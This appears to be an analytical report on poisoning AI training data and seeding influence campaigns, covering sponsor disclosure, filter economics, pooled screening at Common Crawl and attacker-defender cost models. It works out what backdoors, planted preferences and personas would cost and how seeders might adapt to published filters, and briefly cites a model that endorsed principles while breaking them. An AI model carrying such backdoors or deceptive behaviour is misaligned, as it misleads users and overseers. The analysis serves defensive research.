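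Many developers would accept the hopeful stories, because documents about well-behaved AI can improve a model's choices, so publishing them on the web and waiting for a crawler is an inefficient way to deliver them. If 100 volunteers each wrote ten stories of 2,000 words, they would produce about 2.7 million tokens, roughly half a percent of the 500 million that Tice and colleagues added late in training, and filters would discard much of their text. If the volunteers gave the collection directly to a developer, the developer could inspect it, test it and add it at the stage where it works best.

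Inspection matters even when everyone means well. Baines and colleagues trained a model that endorsed a set of principles in conversation while breaking them in its decisions. Hopeful stories could similarly teach a model to sound trustworthy without making it so, and a developer who didn't know about the stories might believe the model was trustworthy. The volunteers may also disagree with the developer, or with each other, about what a good AI would do.

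### What is a notice worth without its page?

Clock Tower X puts the notice naming Israel at the bottom of its pages. In the investigation summarized by the Quincy Institute, Drop Site asked five chatbots about the latest news from Paxpoint.org, one of Clock Tower X's sites. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini passed on the information in the notice, but Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot did not.

This test was small, and it was easy because the question named the site, whereas people usually ask about a subject. When Drop Site asked whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed another Clock Tower X site, Allyvia.org, as its top source. A reader would have had to open the link and scroll to the bottom to learn who paid for the site.

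The notice is even easier to lose in training. Extraction software may discard a footer along with the menus. If the notice survives, it can still be missing from most of the text a model sees. The institute's reports average about 4,500 words, so if a program divides one into 500-word passages, eight of the nine have no notice, and automatic rewriting can remove it from the ninth. Copying to other sites causes the same problem. ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, found that some chatbots had trouble recognizing Russian state content, especially when other outlets had republished it.

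The Justice Department publishes the reports filed under the foreign-agent law, so a government website now hosts copies of Israeli advocacy. Every page of those copies carries the registration unit's stamp, which makes their origin harder to lose than on the institute's own site. But the stamp helps only a model that has learned what the registration unit does.

Developers could fix much of this cheaply for sponsors they know about by attaching the sponsor's name to every passage from a listed site before training or retrieval. At 20 tokens for each 500-token passage, the labels would add 4% to the text from those sites and almost nothing to the whole corpus. Nobody has shown how well a model trained on such labels would recall them when answering a question.

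### The cost of honest persuasion

The more a seeder's pages resemble honest ones, the more honest pages a developer loses by filtering them out. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages about kettles, and the maker of the Brindle kettle wrote 100 of them. If those 100 are keyword spam, a filter might remove 95 of them and only ten of the 900 honest pages. If they are accurate, well-sourced comparisons, they differ from an independent reviewer's mainly in who paid for them. A filter strict enough to remove 95 of them might then also remove 600 honest pages, which would do more harm than the company's text.

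The seeder's costs also rise. Generating 560,000 words costs about $3 at the price of the more expensive model in the study by Slocum and colleagues. If the $100,000 order covered only the institute's first 124 reports, each cost about $800. The difference covers research, editing, planning, compliance and profit, but the filings don't include a breakdown. The average would be lower if the order also covered reports published later in the two months.

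Accuracy carries a further cost if the publisher has to report unfavorable findings too. Let *c* be the cost of an article and *h* the share of findings that help the sponsor. If each unfavorable article cancels out a favorable one, the cost of each net favorable article is

*c* / (2*h* − 1).

At $100 per article, the cost depends heavily on how good the sponsor's case is.

| Share of findings that help the sponsor | Cost of each net favorable article |
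|---|---|
| 90% | $125 |
| 70% | $250 |
| 55% | $1,000 |
| 50% or less | No net gain at any price |

Honest persuasion is cheap for a company with a good kettle but won't help a company sell a bad one. AI developers should want this, but accuracy alone doesn't achieve it, because a publisher can check every fact and then leave out the unfavorable ones. That publisher pays for the checking but avoids the larger cost of disclosing the kettle's flaws.

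Disclosure also makes the sponsor accountable. Because Piro had to register, reporters could trace the institute to the Israeli government within weeks. Chatbots can now retrieve the reporters' articles alongside the institute's reports, and future models may train on both. A sponsor who hides avoids this scrutiny as long as nobody finds out.

### Should developers be neutral?

A neutral developer would apply the same rules to every publisher, whatever its position. It could remove duplicates, spam and text with a concealed sponsor, but it could not remove a report for defending or criticizing Israel.

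The best argument for neutrality is that a developer has far more influence over its model than any seeder does. If it deletes one side's honest arguments, it deliberately does what the seeder was trying to do, at almost no cost. The developer would also have to judge thousands of disputes, often in languages its staff don't read. Judging viewpoints also invites political retaliation. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes how Missouri's attorney general threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta with legal action because their chatbots had allegedly ranked Trump last among five recent presidents on antisemitism.

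The argument against treating pages equally is that it gives the most influence to whoever publishes the most. FDD, a Washington foreign-policy think tank, argues (2026) that language models make propaganda look authoritative when they treat it as reliable and send readers to it. Neutral wording can have a similar effect. In 55 reports, the institute attributes both Israeli and Palestinian casualty and aid figures to "a party to the events", so it presents careful and careless counts in the same way.

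A developer can limit how much text each sponsor contributes while staying neutral about viewpoints. Suppose 300 independent pages discuss a question and one sponsor adds 124, which is 29% of the total. If the developer includes at most ten pages from any one sponsor, that share falls to 3%. The same limit applies to Israel, Russia and the maker of the Brindle.

But a low limit gives sponsors a reason to hide their connection to the pages. Suppose the developer deletes all of a hidden sponsor's pages if it discovers the connection. If a sponsor has 124 pages and the limit for sponsors who disclose is ten, hiding gets more pages in on average unless the developer discovers at least 92% of hidden sponsors. If the limit is 62, disclosing is at least as good as hiding once the developer discovers half of them. A developer who is bad at finding hidden sponsors therefore has to set a fairly high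 limit for those who disclose.

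## Should developers pool their defenses at Common Crawl?

A limit on pages per sponsor works only if the developer knows which sites each sponsor controls. Every developer has to find this out, and many start from the same pages, so they could do the work once and share the results. Common Crawl is an obvious place to do the work because it supplies those pages.

### A small nonprofit with a very large archive

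In a submission to the British government, Common Crawl (2024) said its archive held over 250 billion pages. It estimated that its data makes up 70–90% of the training tokens for nearly all the world's large language models, but didn't explain how it got that figure.

Each crawl is only a sample. Allison (2025) asked in *CC as % of the web?* how much of the web the archive covers, and its director, Rich Skrenta, replied that crawling more aggressively tends to lead into "endless pools of unhelpful content." The crawler prioritizes well-linked sites using harmonic centrality, which Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* describes as harder to manipulate with link farms than PageRank. It also returns less often to pages that rarely change (Common Crawl, 2026), which probably favors sites that publish constantly, such as those in the Pravda network.

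Recent crawls have been smaller. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. The October 2025 crawl collected 2.61 billion pages from 38.5 million domains. Neither announcement explains the difference.

The organization's budget is tiny by the standards of AI companies. Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation* gives these figures from its tax filings.

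| Year | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $451,447 | $170,140 |
| 2023 | $1,297,813 | $600,149 |
| 2024 | $1,467,641 | $1,326,638 |

For 15 years, nearly all of Common Crawl's money came from the family trust of its founder, Gil Elbaz. In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic gave $250,000 each, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site summarizing an investigation by The Atlantic. Together, those gifts made up 39% of the year's revenue. Common Crawl describes AI companies' donations as "a small fraction of our overall operating needs" and denies that any donor controls what it collects or removes. Its description of the donations as small is hard to reconcile with the 2023 accounts, unless its operating needs include services it gets for free, such as Amazon's hosting of the archive.

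### How much do the leading developers depend on it?

The Mozilla Foundation (2024) found that at least 64% of 47 language models had trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl. The archive supplied over 80% of the tokens OpenAI collected for GPT-3, its 2020 model, but 60% of the training mix, because OpenAI sampled its other sources more heavily.

Leading developers now have sources other than Common Crawl. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot. Search Engine Journal points out that GPTBot fetches a page for OpenAI alone, while a page in Common Crawl is available to everyone. Documents leaked from Meta listed about 6 million websites from which the company had collected data.

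Developers also license text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Le Monde admitted OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements but blocked other AI crawlers. Developers may also get text from other companies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* that the newspapers accuse Brave, a browser and search company, of selling scraped articles to AI firms.

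Outsiders can't tell how much of a current commercial model's training text comes through Common Crawl, so 70–90% may be too high for the largest companies. Screening at Common Crawl would therefore help open models and small developers most. A large developer could still use a shared list of domains to screen pages from its own crawler.

### One planted page can reach many models

Getting 250 documents from a seeder's own site into one corpus costs about $2,800 at the hypothetical ten cents per article. If 20 developers build similar corpora from Common Crawl, the same documents may reach all 20, which lowers the cost to $140 per model. If only one developer removes the documents, it protects its own model but hardly deters the seeder, who still reaches the other 19 for about $147 each. If all 20 remove them, the seeder has spent $2,800 and reached none of the models.

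Pooling also avoids repeated work. The hypothetical two-stage screen of 10 billion documents would cost about $47,000, including human review. If 20 developers each ran it, they would spend $940,000 in total. Screening one Common Crawl release of about 2.16 billion pages would cost about $10,000. At one release a month, that comes to $120,000 a year, or 9% of what the organization spent in 2024. Only about a third of the pages in the August 2026 crawl were at new addresses. Screening just those would cost less, but it would miss comments added to old pages and changes made by new owners of expired domains.

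Developers would save more by sharing lists of suspect domains than by sharing the work of screening for them. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi used published research to compile a list of 306 domains linked to the Pravda network, then checked 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents against it. The check took 1,482 hours of processor time, or about $74 at a hypothetical five cents an hour. Most of the cost is in finding the domains, which one team can do for everybody.

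But each developer would rather have others pay. Suppose the $120,000 screen is worth $30,000 a year to each of three large developers, which already have good filters, and $6,000 to each of 20 small ones. The total benefit is $210,000, but no developer would gain by paying the full $120,000 alone. If the large developers paid $20,000 each and the small ones $3,000, all of them would gain. But any of them could then stop paying and still use the results, because Common Crawl gives its data away.

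Small developers gain the most from pooled defenses relative to what they could do alone, and some, such as university groups, may have no money to contribute. Charging for access would stop free riding, but it would exclude developers who can't pay, and seeders could still reach their models.

At this price, large developers could pay for everyone. The $500,000 that OpenAI and Anthropic gave Common Crawl in 2023 would cover the hypothetical screen for about four years. It would be harder to keep donors from influencing what the screen flags, since an AI company might not want its own promotional pages labeled.

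### What could developers share?

| Form of pooling | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labels attached to pages | Each developer decides what to do with a flagged page | Someone has to label every new crawl |
| Lists of campaign domains | Almost free to apply | Misses copies and comments on other sites |
| Joint audits | Reveal which campaigns get past existing filters | Remove nothing themselves |
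| Removal at the source | Protects developers who do no screening | Hides evidence and imposes one decision on everyone |

Web documents already have labels for other purposes. Common Crawl's *Announcing GneissWeb Annotations* (2025) describes quality and subject labels, made with IBM's tools, for every address in its crawls and for whole sites. Idahl and colleagues released over three billion document annotations covering major training corpora. A label warning that a page matches a known campaign would take the same form, and whoever wrote the label could correct it without changing the archive.

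A shared list also has a precedent. Common Crawl (2025) began publishing the legal requests it receives from site owners who want to be left out, so that users of its data know about them. A list of campaign domains could work similarly, although the sites on it wouldn't have asked to be listed.

When DFRLab audited Common Crawl, it couldn't test any company's private filters. In a joint audit, researchers could give every developer the same sample of known campaign pages. Each developer would run the sample through its private filters and report only how much passed.

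Deleting planted text from Common Crawl's archive is the least practical option. Skrenta told The Atlantic that the archive's file format is meant to be "immutable." PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* explains that the organization leaves unwanted addresses out of later crawls but doesn't edit crawls it has already published. Editing those crawls wouldn't change the copies in more than 50 derived datasets, which people have downloaded tens of millions of times. It would also destroy the evidence that DFRLab and Brandizzi used.

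### The Global Disinformation Index's exclusion list

GDI proposes a "dynamic exclusion list" of sites attributed to known malicious state actors, which maintainers would update as sites appear and move. GDI calls this a partial solution. When it tried such a list on Claude, the answers did not measurably change.

That test concerned retrieval. A list might be more useful for training, because a developer can search the whole corpus for text copied from the listed sites. It would still miss a paraphrase on an unlisted site.

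Listing sites by who controls them is more defensible than listing them by whether they are right, because investigators can publish evidence of control and others can check it. But GDI has also rated sites for the advertising industry on broader grounds. In 2024, the British opinion website UnHerd reported that a GDI rating had cost it advertising, and that GDI refused to change the rating after a second review, citing "anti-LGBTQI+ narratives." An archive used by thousands of people would face many more such decisions if its list covered opinions as well as covert state control.

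### What happened with spam and malware lists

Email providers have shared blocklists since the 1990s. Spamhaus, for example, lists internet addresses that send spam, and mail servers around the world check incoming messages against its lists. Google's Safe Browsing similarly lists dangerous websites, and competing browsers use it. Rival companies can therefore share a defense for decades when it is cheap to use and all of them face the same attackers.

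Mistakes spread just as widely. Many providers can end up rejecting email from an honest business because it shares a server with a spammer. Both services let owners ask for a review, which works fairly well because a reviewer can check whether a server still sends spam or a page still carries malware. Reviewers have no comparable test for a slanted article, so appeals would take longer and settle fewer disputes.

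Listing someone can also lead to a lawsuit. The marketing company e360 Insight won an $11.7 million default judgment against Spamhaus in 2006. An appeals court reduced the award to $3 in 2011, but five years of litigation would strain an organization with Common Crawl's budget.

### Would seeders find one filter easier to beat?

If every developer used the same filter, a seeder would have to study only one. Suppose 20 developers each have a filter that stops a given campaign 90% of the time, and the filters fail independently. Replacing them with one equally good shared filter wouldn't change the average number of models the campaign reaches, but it would raise the chance of reaching all of them from almost zero to 10%.

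| Defense | Average number of models reached | Chance of reaching all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 separate filters | 2 | Almost none |
| One shared filter | 2 | 10% |
| One shared filter, after the seeder learns to pass it half the time | 10 | 50% |
| The same weakened shared filter, plus the 20 separate ones | 1 | Almost none |

A shared filter is useful even after seeders have partly defeated it, as long as developers keep their own filters. The danger is that developers cut back on private screening because they think the archive has done it for them. Labeling suspect text reduces this danger more than removing it does, because developers can combine the labels with other evidence. Seeders can already study how the archive selects sites. *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026) presents Common Crawl's free guide for marketers, which covers how links determine crawl priority.

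Campaigns could also use a public list to learn when to move to a new domain. A new domain is cheap, but it starts without links or history. Common Crawl saved very few articles from Pravda's English-language site at first, so moving could set back a similar campaign by months. Using an expired domain with good links would shorten the delay. Keeping the list secret for a few months would help developers catch sites before they move, but during that time small developers outside the group would get no warning, and the owners of wrongly listed sites couldn't appeal.

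Common Crawl doesn't want to judge its contents. Skrenta told The Atlantic, "We can't police that whole thing." In its submission to the British government, Common Crawl likewise argued that users of the data should apply any exclusions. It could keep to that position by hosting labels from several named outside groups without endorsing any of them, though choosing the groups would still involve some judgment.

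### Reputable publishers are leaving the archive

Shared screening can't add honest pages that the archive never collects. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites for robots.txt files, which sites use to tell crawlers which pages they may fetch. They found that 9.5% of the sites disallowed Common Crawl's crawler and 10.6% disallowed GPTBot.

The differences among 3,668 news outlets were much larger. The researchers used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses outlets' reliability and politics.

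| Rating for factual reporting | Outlets that block GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High | 55.4% |
| Mixed | 8.4% |
| Low | 3.7% |

Among politically neutral outlets, 58% blocked OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. The paper doesn't give the same breakdown for Common Crawl's crawler, but it reports a similar pattern for both crawlers when websites are sorted by the politics of their audiences.

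If the same rates applied to Common Crawl, an archive that began with 100 highly factual outlets and 100 unreliable ones would keep about 45 of the first group and 96 of the second. The unreliable outlets' share would rise from 50% to 68%, even if they published no more than before.

The text in FineWeb has shifted in the same direction. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of its tokens from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. By one measure, the share from strongly partisan websites rose from 27.7% to 31.0%, though other figures in the paper imply a larger rise. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused the shift.

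A quality classifier wouldn't reveal the problem. The share of FineWeb that scored high enough for FineWeb-Edu rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterward, probably because the classifier scores pages mostly on how they read.

Publishers are leaving Common Crawl mainly over copyright and payment. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that one entry in the opt-out registry covers more than 900 news sites. In its *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026), the News Media Alliance complains that some members asked for removal over two and a half years earlier without success. Because these reliable older articles haven't been deleted, developers can still use them for now, but they don't help with new events, where a seeder can most easily create a data void.

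Large developers can license the newspapers missing from Common Crawl, but small ones usually can't, so planted text may become a larger share of what small developers train on. Common Crawl suggests keeping the archive free and charging a fee when companies use the text in commercial AI products. That would give publishers a reason to stay without charging university researchers, but publishers would have to trust the companies to report what they use.

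## Who pays more per unit of influence, the seeder or the defender?

Getting pages into a corpus gives a seeder no influence unless the pages change the model and the change lasts through post-training. The price of influence therefore has more terms than *cn/p*.

Suppose a seeder spends a fixed amount *F* on domains, accounts and research, plus *c* on each attempt to plant a document. Getting *n* documents into the corpus costs *F* + *nc/p*. If those documents shift the model's answers by *D* percentage points before post-training, and a share *r* of the shift survives it, each lasting point costs

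(*F* + *nc/p*) / (*rD*).

Different defenses change different terms.

| Defense | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Filters, screening and blocklists | Lower *p* |
| Removing near-copies | Raises *c*, because the seeder has to reword each page |
| Distrusting new sites | Raises *F* |
| More honest text on the topic | Raises *n* |
| Post-training | Lowers *r* |

Halving *r* always doubles the price, but halving *p* doubles only the *nc/p* part, so it raises the price only slightly for a seeder who spent mostly on domains.

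### A backdoor, a preference and a persona

The table applies the formula to four hypothetical campaigns. The saboteur plants a gibberish backdoor through comments, at a cost of one cent per page tried and with the 0.13% chance of inclusion that Graf and colleagues estimated. The other seeders publish on their own sites, at a cost of ten cents per article and with a 0.9% chance of inclusion.

The two preference campaigns also spend $2,000 on domains. Each gets one page into the corpus for every honest page on the topic. This shifts the base model by an assumed 20 points, and 14% of the shift survives post-training, as it did in the largest model Graf and colleagues trained.

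| Campaign | Documents needed | Attempts | Total cost | Cost per lasting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor | 250 | 192,000 | $1,900 | $19 if it fully survives |
| Preference, 40 honest pages on the topic | 40 | 4,400 | $2,400 | $870 |
| Preference, 1 million honest pages | 1 million | 111 million | $11.1 million | $4 million |
| Badly behaved persona | 100 million | 11 billion | $1.1 billion | Possibly no lasting effect at any price |

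A point means something different in each kind of campaign, so the last column can't rank a backdoor against a preference.

The backdoor is so cheap that better filters hardly matter. If the developer halves *p*, the share of attempts that get through, the cost rises to $3,800, still a trivial expense for a government contractor. To raise the cost to $1 million by filtering alone, the developer would have to let through only one attempt in 400,000, about 1/520 of the current share.

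But $1,900 may be too low. The documents that Souly and colleagues planted averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments in the HALFLIFE test averaged about 50. If the amount of planted text matters more than the number of documents, the saboteur needs about 34 times as many comments, which would cost $65,000.

Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the 250-document study, suggests that the amount of planted text matters, since an attacker who was sure of getting one page into the training data could make that page longer. But in the same study, when Souly and colleagues put more planted samples in each training batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They suspect that the model must be updated on planted text a certain number of separate times. One enormous page might therefore work much less well than 250 ordinary ones, and many developers drop very long documents anyway.

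More dangerous backdoors also cost more. The one that made an agent run an attacker's command took roughly half a million documents in its main test. At the same prices, an attempt would take $3.8 million and 385 million pages.

For preferences, the amount of honest text matters most. Halving *p* adds $11.1 million to the seeder's cost on the well-covered topic, but only $444 on the thinly covered one, where the maker of the Brindle kettle spends most of its $2,400 on domains.

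A thinly covered topic is cheap to influence partly because few people ask about it. A lasting point means one extra recommendation for every 100 times people ask the chatbot to compare the two kettles. If one in five of those extra recommendations leads to a sale with a $15 profit, the company needs about 29,000 comparisons to recover its $870 before the developer replaces the model. That seems unlikely for a kettle that only 40 pages discuss.

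For the persona campaign, we assume that planted text has to make up 1% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the share that Tice and colleagues used. That is 100 billion tokens, or 100 million documents of 1,000 tokens. Writing them is affordable. In April 2026, Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, listed a price of $0.28 per million tokens for text from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small Chinese model, which puts the total at $28,000. With GPT-5.5, the most expensive model on the list, the total would be $3 million.

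Placing the documents is much harder. At a 0.9% chance of inclusion, the seeder has to publish 11 billion articles to get 100 million included. That is about five times as many pages as Common Crawl collects in a month. The Pravda network, at 18,000 articles a day, would need 15 years to publish even 100 million. The formula doesn't hold at this scale because it uses a fixed *p*, and no crawler would save the same share of pages from a campaign larger than its whole monthly archive.

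The campaign would also be easy to notice. If 100 million of the 10 billion documents were planted, 91% of the hypothetical detector's flags would be correct, whereas the same detector was almost useless against 250 planted documents.

Even then, the seeder might pay for the opposite of what they wanted. When Tice and colleagues spread documents about badly behaved AI throughout training, post-training more than reversed the effect, so *r* was negative. With documents about well-behaved AI, about 69% of the shift survived post-training. Planted text also competes with plenty of other text. The word list that Tice and colleagues used to remove text about AI and menacing nonhuman minds flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, though some of that was probably harmless or irrelevant.

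### The developer's bill

A seeder pays for each campaign, while a developer pays mostly for each corpus it screens. The hypothetical two-stage screen of 10 billion documents costs about $47,000, including human review, whether the corpus contains one campaign or a thousand. If we assume that losing good text to the screen adds about $3,000, the total is about $50,000.

The expected cost of failures does grow with the number of campaigns. If each campaign has a 1 in 1,000 chance of forcing the developer to retrain a $2.75 million model, it adds $2,750 to the developer's expected cost. The total is $52,750 with one campaign, but the average per campaign falls to $3,250 with 100 campaigns and $2,800 with 1,000. However many campaigns there are, the average stays above $2,750, which is more than the $1,900 a seeder spends on the backdoor. Once there are enough campaigns, the developer saves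 more by making failures cheaper to repair than by making screening cheaper.

These averages include filters that the developer would have bought anyway. To judge additional spending, suppose an extra classifier costs $8,000 to run and halves *p*, and the seeders spend enough to keep the same influence.

| Seeders the classifier affects | Extra cost to them | Extra cost per dollar of defense |
|---|---|---|
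| One preference campaign on a thinly covered topic | $444 | $0.06 |
| One backdoor campaign | $1,900 | $0.24 |
| 100 backdoor campaigns | $192,000 | $24 |
| One preference campaign on a well-covered topic | $11.1 million | $1,389 |

The classifier is poor value against a single saboteur but very good value against many. Some seeders would give up rather than pay more, which is even better for the developer.

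### Why dollars don't settle it

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) notes that each side's investment can be measured in money, in capabilities or in how much the spending hurts. Money is the easiest to count, but it can mislead because the same sum hurts some actors more than others. A small kettle company might hesitate to spend $1,900, while a state that wants to disrupt a rival's AI would not. For defenders, $47,000 is trivial to OpenAI but could be a large part of a university group's budget.

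Spending more doesn't guarantee better protection either. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) reports that American banks spent less on security than European ones and suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. When an American customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money or prove the customer wrong. In Britain, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson and Moore say in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that British bank staff knew nobody would take complaints seriously and became careless. They conclude that systems are especially likely to fail when the people guarding them don't bear the loss.

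AI developers bear only some of the losses their models cause. If a chatbot starts producing gibberish, customers complain and the developer bears the loss. If it recommends the worse of two kettles, the loss falls on the buyer, who probably never learns why it was recommended. Developers therefore have a strong reason to look for backdoors and a weak one to look for small commercial biases, even if those biases cost the public more in total.

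The value of a defense also depends on how it combines with other defenses. Anderson and Moore describe a medieval city in which each family guards one stretch of the wall. In a siege, the city is only as safe as the laziest family's stretch, but in a war of attrition its safety depends on the families' combined effort.

A planted page has to pass every filter on its route, so three independent filters that each stop half of the planted pages leave only an eighth of them. But a seeder can choose among routes, such as comments or its own websites, and will take the cheapest. Getting 250 documents into a corpus costs about $1,900 through comments and $2,800 through the seeder's own site, so a developer who removes every web comment from the corpus raises the seeder's cost by only about $900.

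### Who has to commit first?

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the planted text before the developer inspects the corpus and the finished model. The seeder may have spent the money months before training begins, which leaves time for the developer to change its filters or for researchers to expose the campaign. A page also has to get past the filters again each time the developer builds a new corpus from the archive.

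Secrecy makes this worse for the seeder, who doesn't know *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If *p* could be anywhere from 0.013% to 0.13%, a saboteur has to make ten times as many attempts to be safe, which costs $19,000 instead of $1,900. Guarding against bad luck costs much less. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, a saboteur who aims for about 284 documents instead of 250 has roughly a 98% chance of getting at least 250. A new model may be the only feedback, so the saboteur gets perhaps one or two chances a year to learn from mistakes.

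*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) models this kind of contest as a game between a leader, who acts first, and a follower, who sees the leader's move and responds. It shows that the side that adapts more slowly leads. If an email provider leaves its spam filter alone for months, spammers can study it and write emails that pass, so the provider leads. If the provider retrains the filter every few hours and the spammers adapt only once a week, the spammers lead, and they have to write emails that will still pass after the filter is retrained.

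In game theory, neither leading nor following is better in general. But for one common type of classifier, Zrnic and colleagues prove that both sides do better when the people being classified lead. This is probably because a filter that must stay unchanged for months has to allow for gaming in advance, which makes honest people work harder to pass it.

In this game, a developer that keeps adjusting its filters until training starts is the follower. Being the follower helps only if the developer can see what the seeders did. The follower is assumed to have correctly labeled examples to learn from. Developers can get these for the Pravda network, which researchers have mapped in detail, but they have none for 250 comments that nobody noticed.

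Against the seeder's disadvantages in timing stands the freedom to choose the target. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs. A lone attacker tests it for 1,000 hours a year and finds one. The defender tests it for 10 million hours and finds 100,000, yet has only a 10% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (The bug rate in the example actually implies 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which makes the argument stronger.)

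Thinly covered topics resemble those bugs. If there are a million of them and a developer checks 10,000, there is a 99% chance that it will not check the founding date of the Brindle. The comparison overstates the seeder's advantage in one respect, because a single bug can be enough to break into a computer, while a seeder has to get many pages past the filters and then wait for a model to learn from them.

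Anderson also suggests that the defender may escape if one change fixes a whole class of bugs, as a new compiler can, or if engineers keep the critical part of a system small enough to check completely. Developers have rough equivalents. Automatic rewriting removes nearly all gibberish triggers without anyone having to find them, and a developer could take its medical text only from sources it has vetted. Both make the text somewhat less varied, and neither would help with the kettle's founding date.

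### What happens when both sides spend more?

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how the balance changes as both sides' spending grows. In one of their models, a system has *N* weak points, and the attacker and defender each find some of them at random. If the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds and fixes *B*, the attacker can expect to have

*A*(*N* − *B*)/*N*

that still work. Take the million thinly covered topics again. If each side finds 10,000, the seeder has 9,900 that the developer has missed. At 500,000 each, the number peaks at 250,000. At a million each, it falls to zero, because the developer has covered everything. More spending by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe also find in a model of ground invasions.

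The pattern assumes that the defender can eventually cover every weak point and that fully covering a point defeats the attack there. Both assumptions may fail here. Seeders can keep creating new topics to cover by inventing events. The second assumption roughly holds for a false founding date, which enough honest pages would outweigh, but honest pages don't disable a secret trigger, however many topics they cover.

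For missile defense, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that more spending by both sides will favor the attacker at every level of spending. An interceptor can stop only one missile, and some interceptors always miss, so doubling the number of both missiles and interceptors doubles the number of missiles that get through. Filters have an advantage over interceptors because each filter examines every document. The table compares the two, assuming that each interceptor or filter stops half of what it meets. The last column assumes that a tenth of the planted documents look so much like honest ones that no filter stops them.

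| Both sides' spending | Missiles or planted documents | Get past interceptors, one per missile | Get past independent filters | Get past filters if a tenth are unstoppable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (one filter) | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 550 |
| 2× (two filters) | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 650 |
| 4× (four filters) | 4,000 | 2,000 | 250 | 625 |
| 8× (eight filters) | 8,000 | 4,000 | 31 | 828 |

If the filters make unrelated mistakes, the developer eventually gains a large spending advantage over the seeder. But if some planted text gets past all of them, the seeder gains from further spending, however many filters the developer adds. Fluent, original pages with a false or slanted claim are the most likely to get through. Adding filters also deletes more honest text. If each filter removes 5% of it, eight remove about a third.

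### Open pipelines and cheap AI labor

If a developer publishes its filters, a seeder can run a page through the same software and see at once whether it passes, without having to guess *p* or wait for a new model. If the developer also keeps those filters in place for a long time, it becomes the leader in the game that Zrnic and colleagues describe, and seeders can adapt to its filters.

So far, the measured benefit of publication to seeders is modest. Rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style cut the number needed to pass one published classifier by about 40%, and repeatedly revising planted comments brought no significant gain. Graf and colleagues warn that open developers may be more exposed, but say nobody has yet worked out how much an attacker could do with the extra information. Publication also helps defenders, because outsiders can search an open corpus for planted text. The developer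 can still change its filters before building the next corpus, but those changes don't protect existing copies. A team that trains on a dataset published in 2024 has only the defenses used at the time, unless it screens the text again.

Graf and colleagues see a similar danger for smaller languages, where planted text can more easily make up a large share of the existing text. One percent of a 10-trillion-token corpus is 100 million documents, while one percent of the 1.37 million documents in the combined Somali collection is only about 14,000. The Pravda network publishes that many in less than a day.

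Cheaper AI labor helps the largest campaigns most. Suppose AI agents cut the cost of each attempt to plant text on a seeder's own site from ten cents to a tenth of a cent.

| Campaign | Cost at 10 cents per attempt | Cost at 0.1 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Preference, 40 honest pages | $2,444 | $2,004 |
| Preference, 1 million honest pages | $11.1 million | $113,000 |
| Persona | $1.1 billion | $11 million |

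The small campaign's cost would barely change because most of it goes to domains. The persona campaign would become cheaper than Clock Tower X's contracts with Israel, so its price would no longer rule it out, but the seeder would still have to get 11 billion articles crawled without anyone noticing.

Developers can also save money by using small models. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* reports that a model with 1 billion parameters rewrites web pages for training as well as larger ones do. Small models trained on its output averaged 15.3 on a set of tests, while those trained on the output of a 27-billion-parameter model averaged 14.8. The researchers produced such text for as little as one-thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods. Rewritten text also makes models better, so some developers will pay for this defense for that reason alone.

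The researchers' standard recipe weakens the protection by mixing rewritten text half and half with original pages. If a developer rewrote a random half of its pages and left the rest unchanged, the gibberish backdoor would cost about twice as much to plant, compared with 80 times as much if it rewrote every page. About two thirds of planted preferences would survive even in the rewritten half.

Both sides can also use AI to search for thinly covered topics. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the defender benefits when the two sides' discoveries overlap, and they think automated tools may make overlap more common. If a seeder and a developer ask similar models which topics have little coverage on the web, they will probably get similar lists. A developer that asks can then check the pages on those topics before training.
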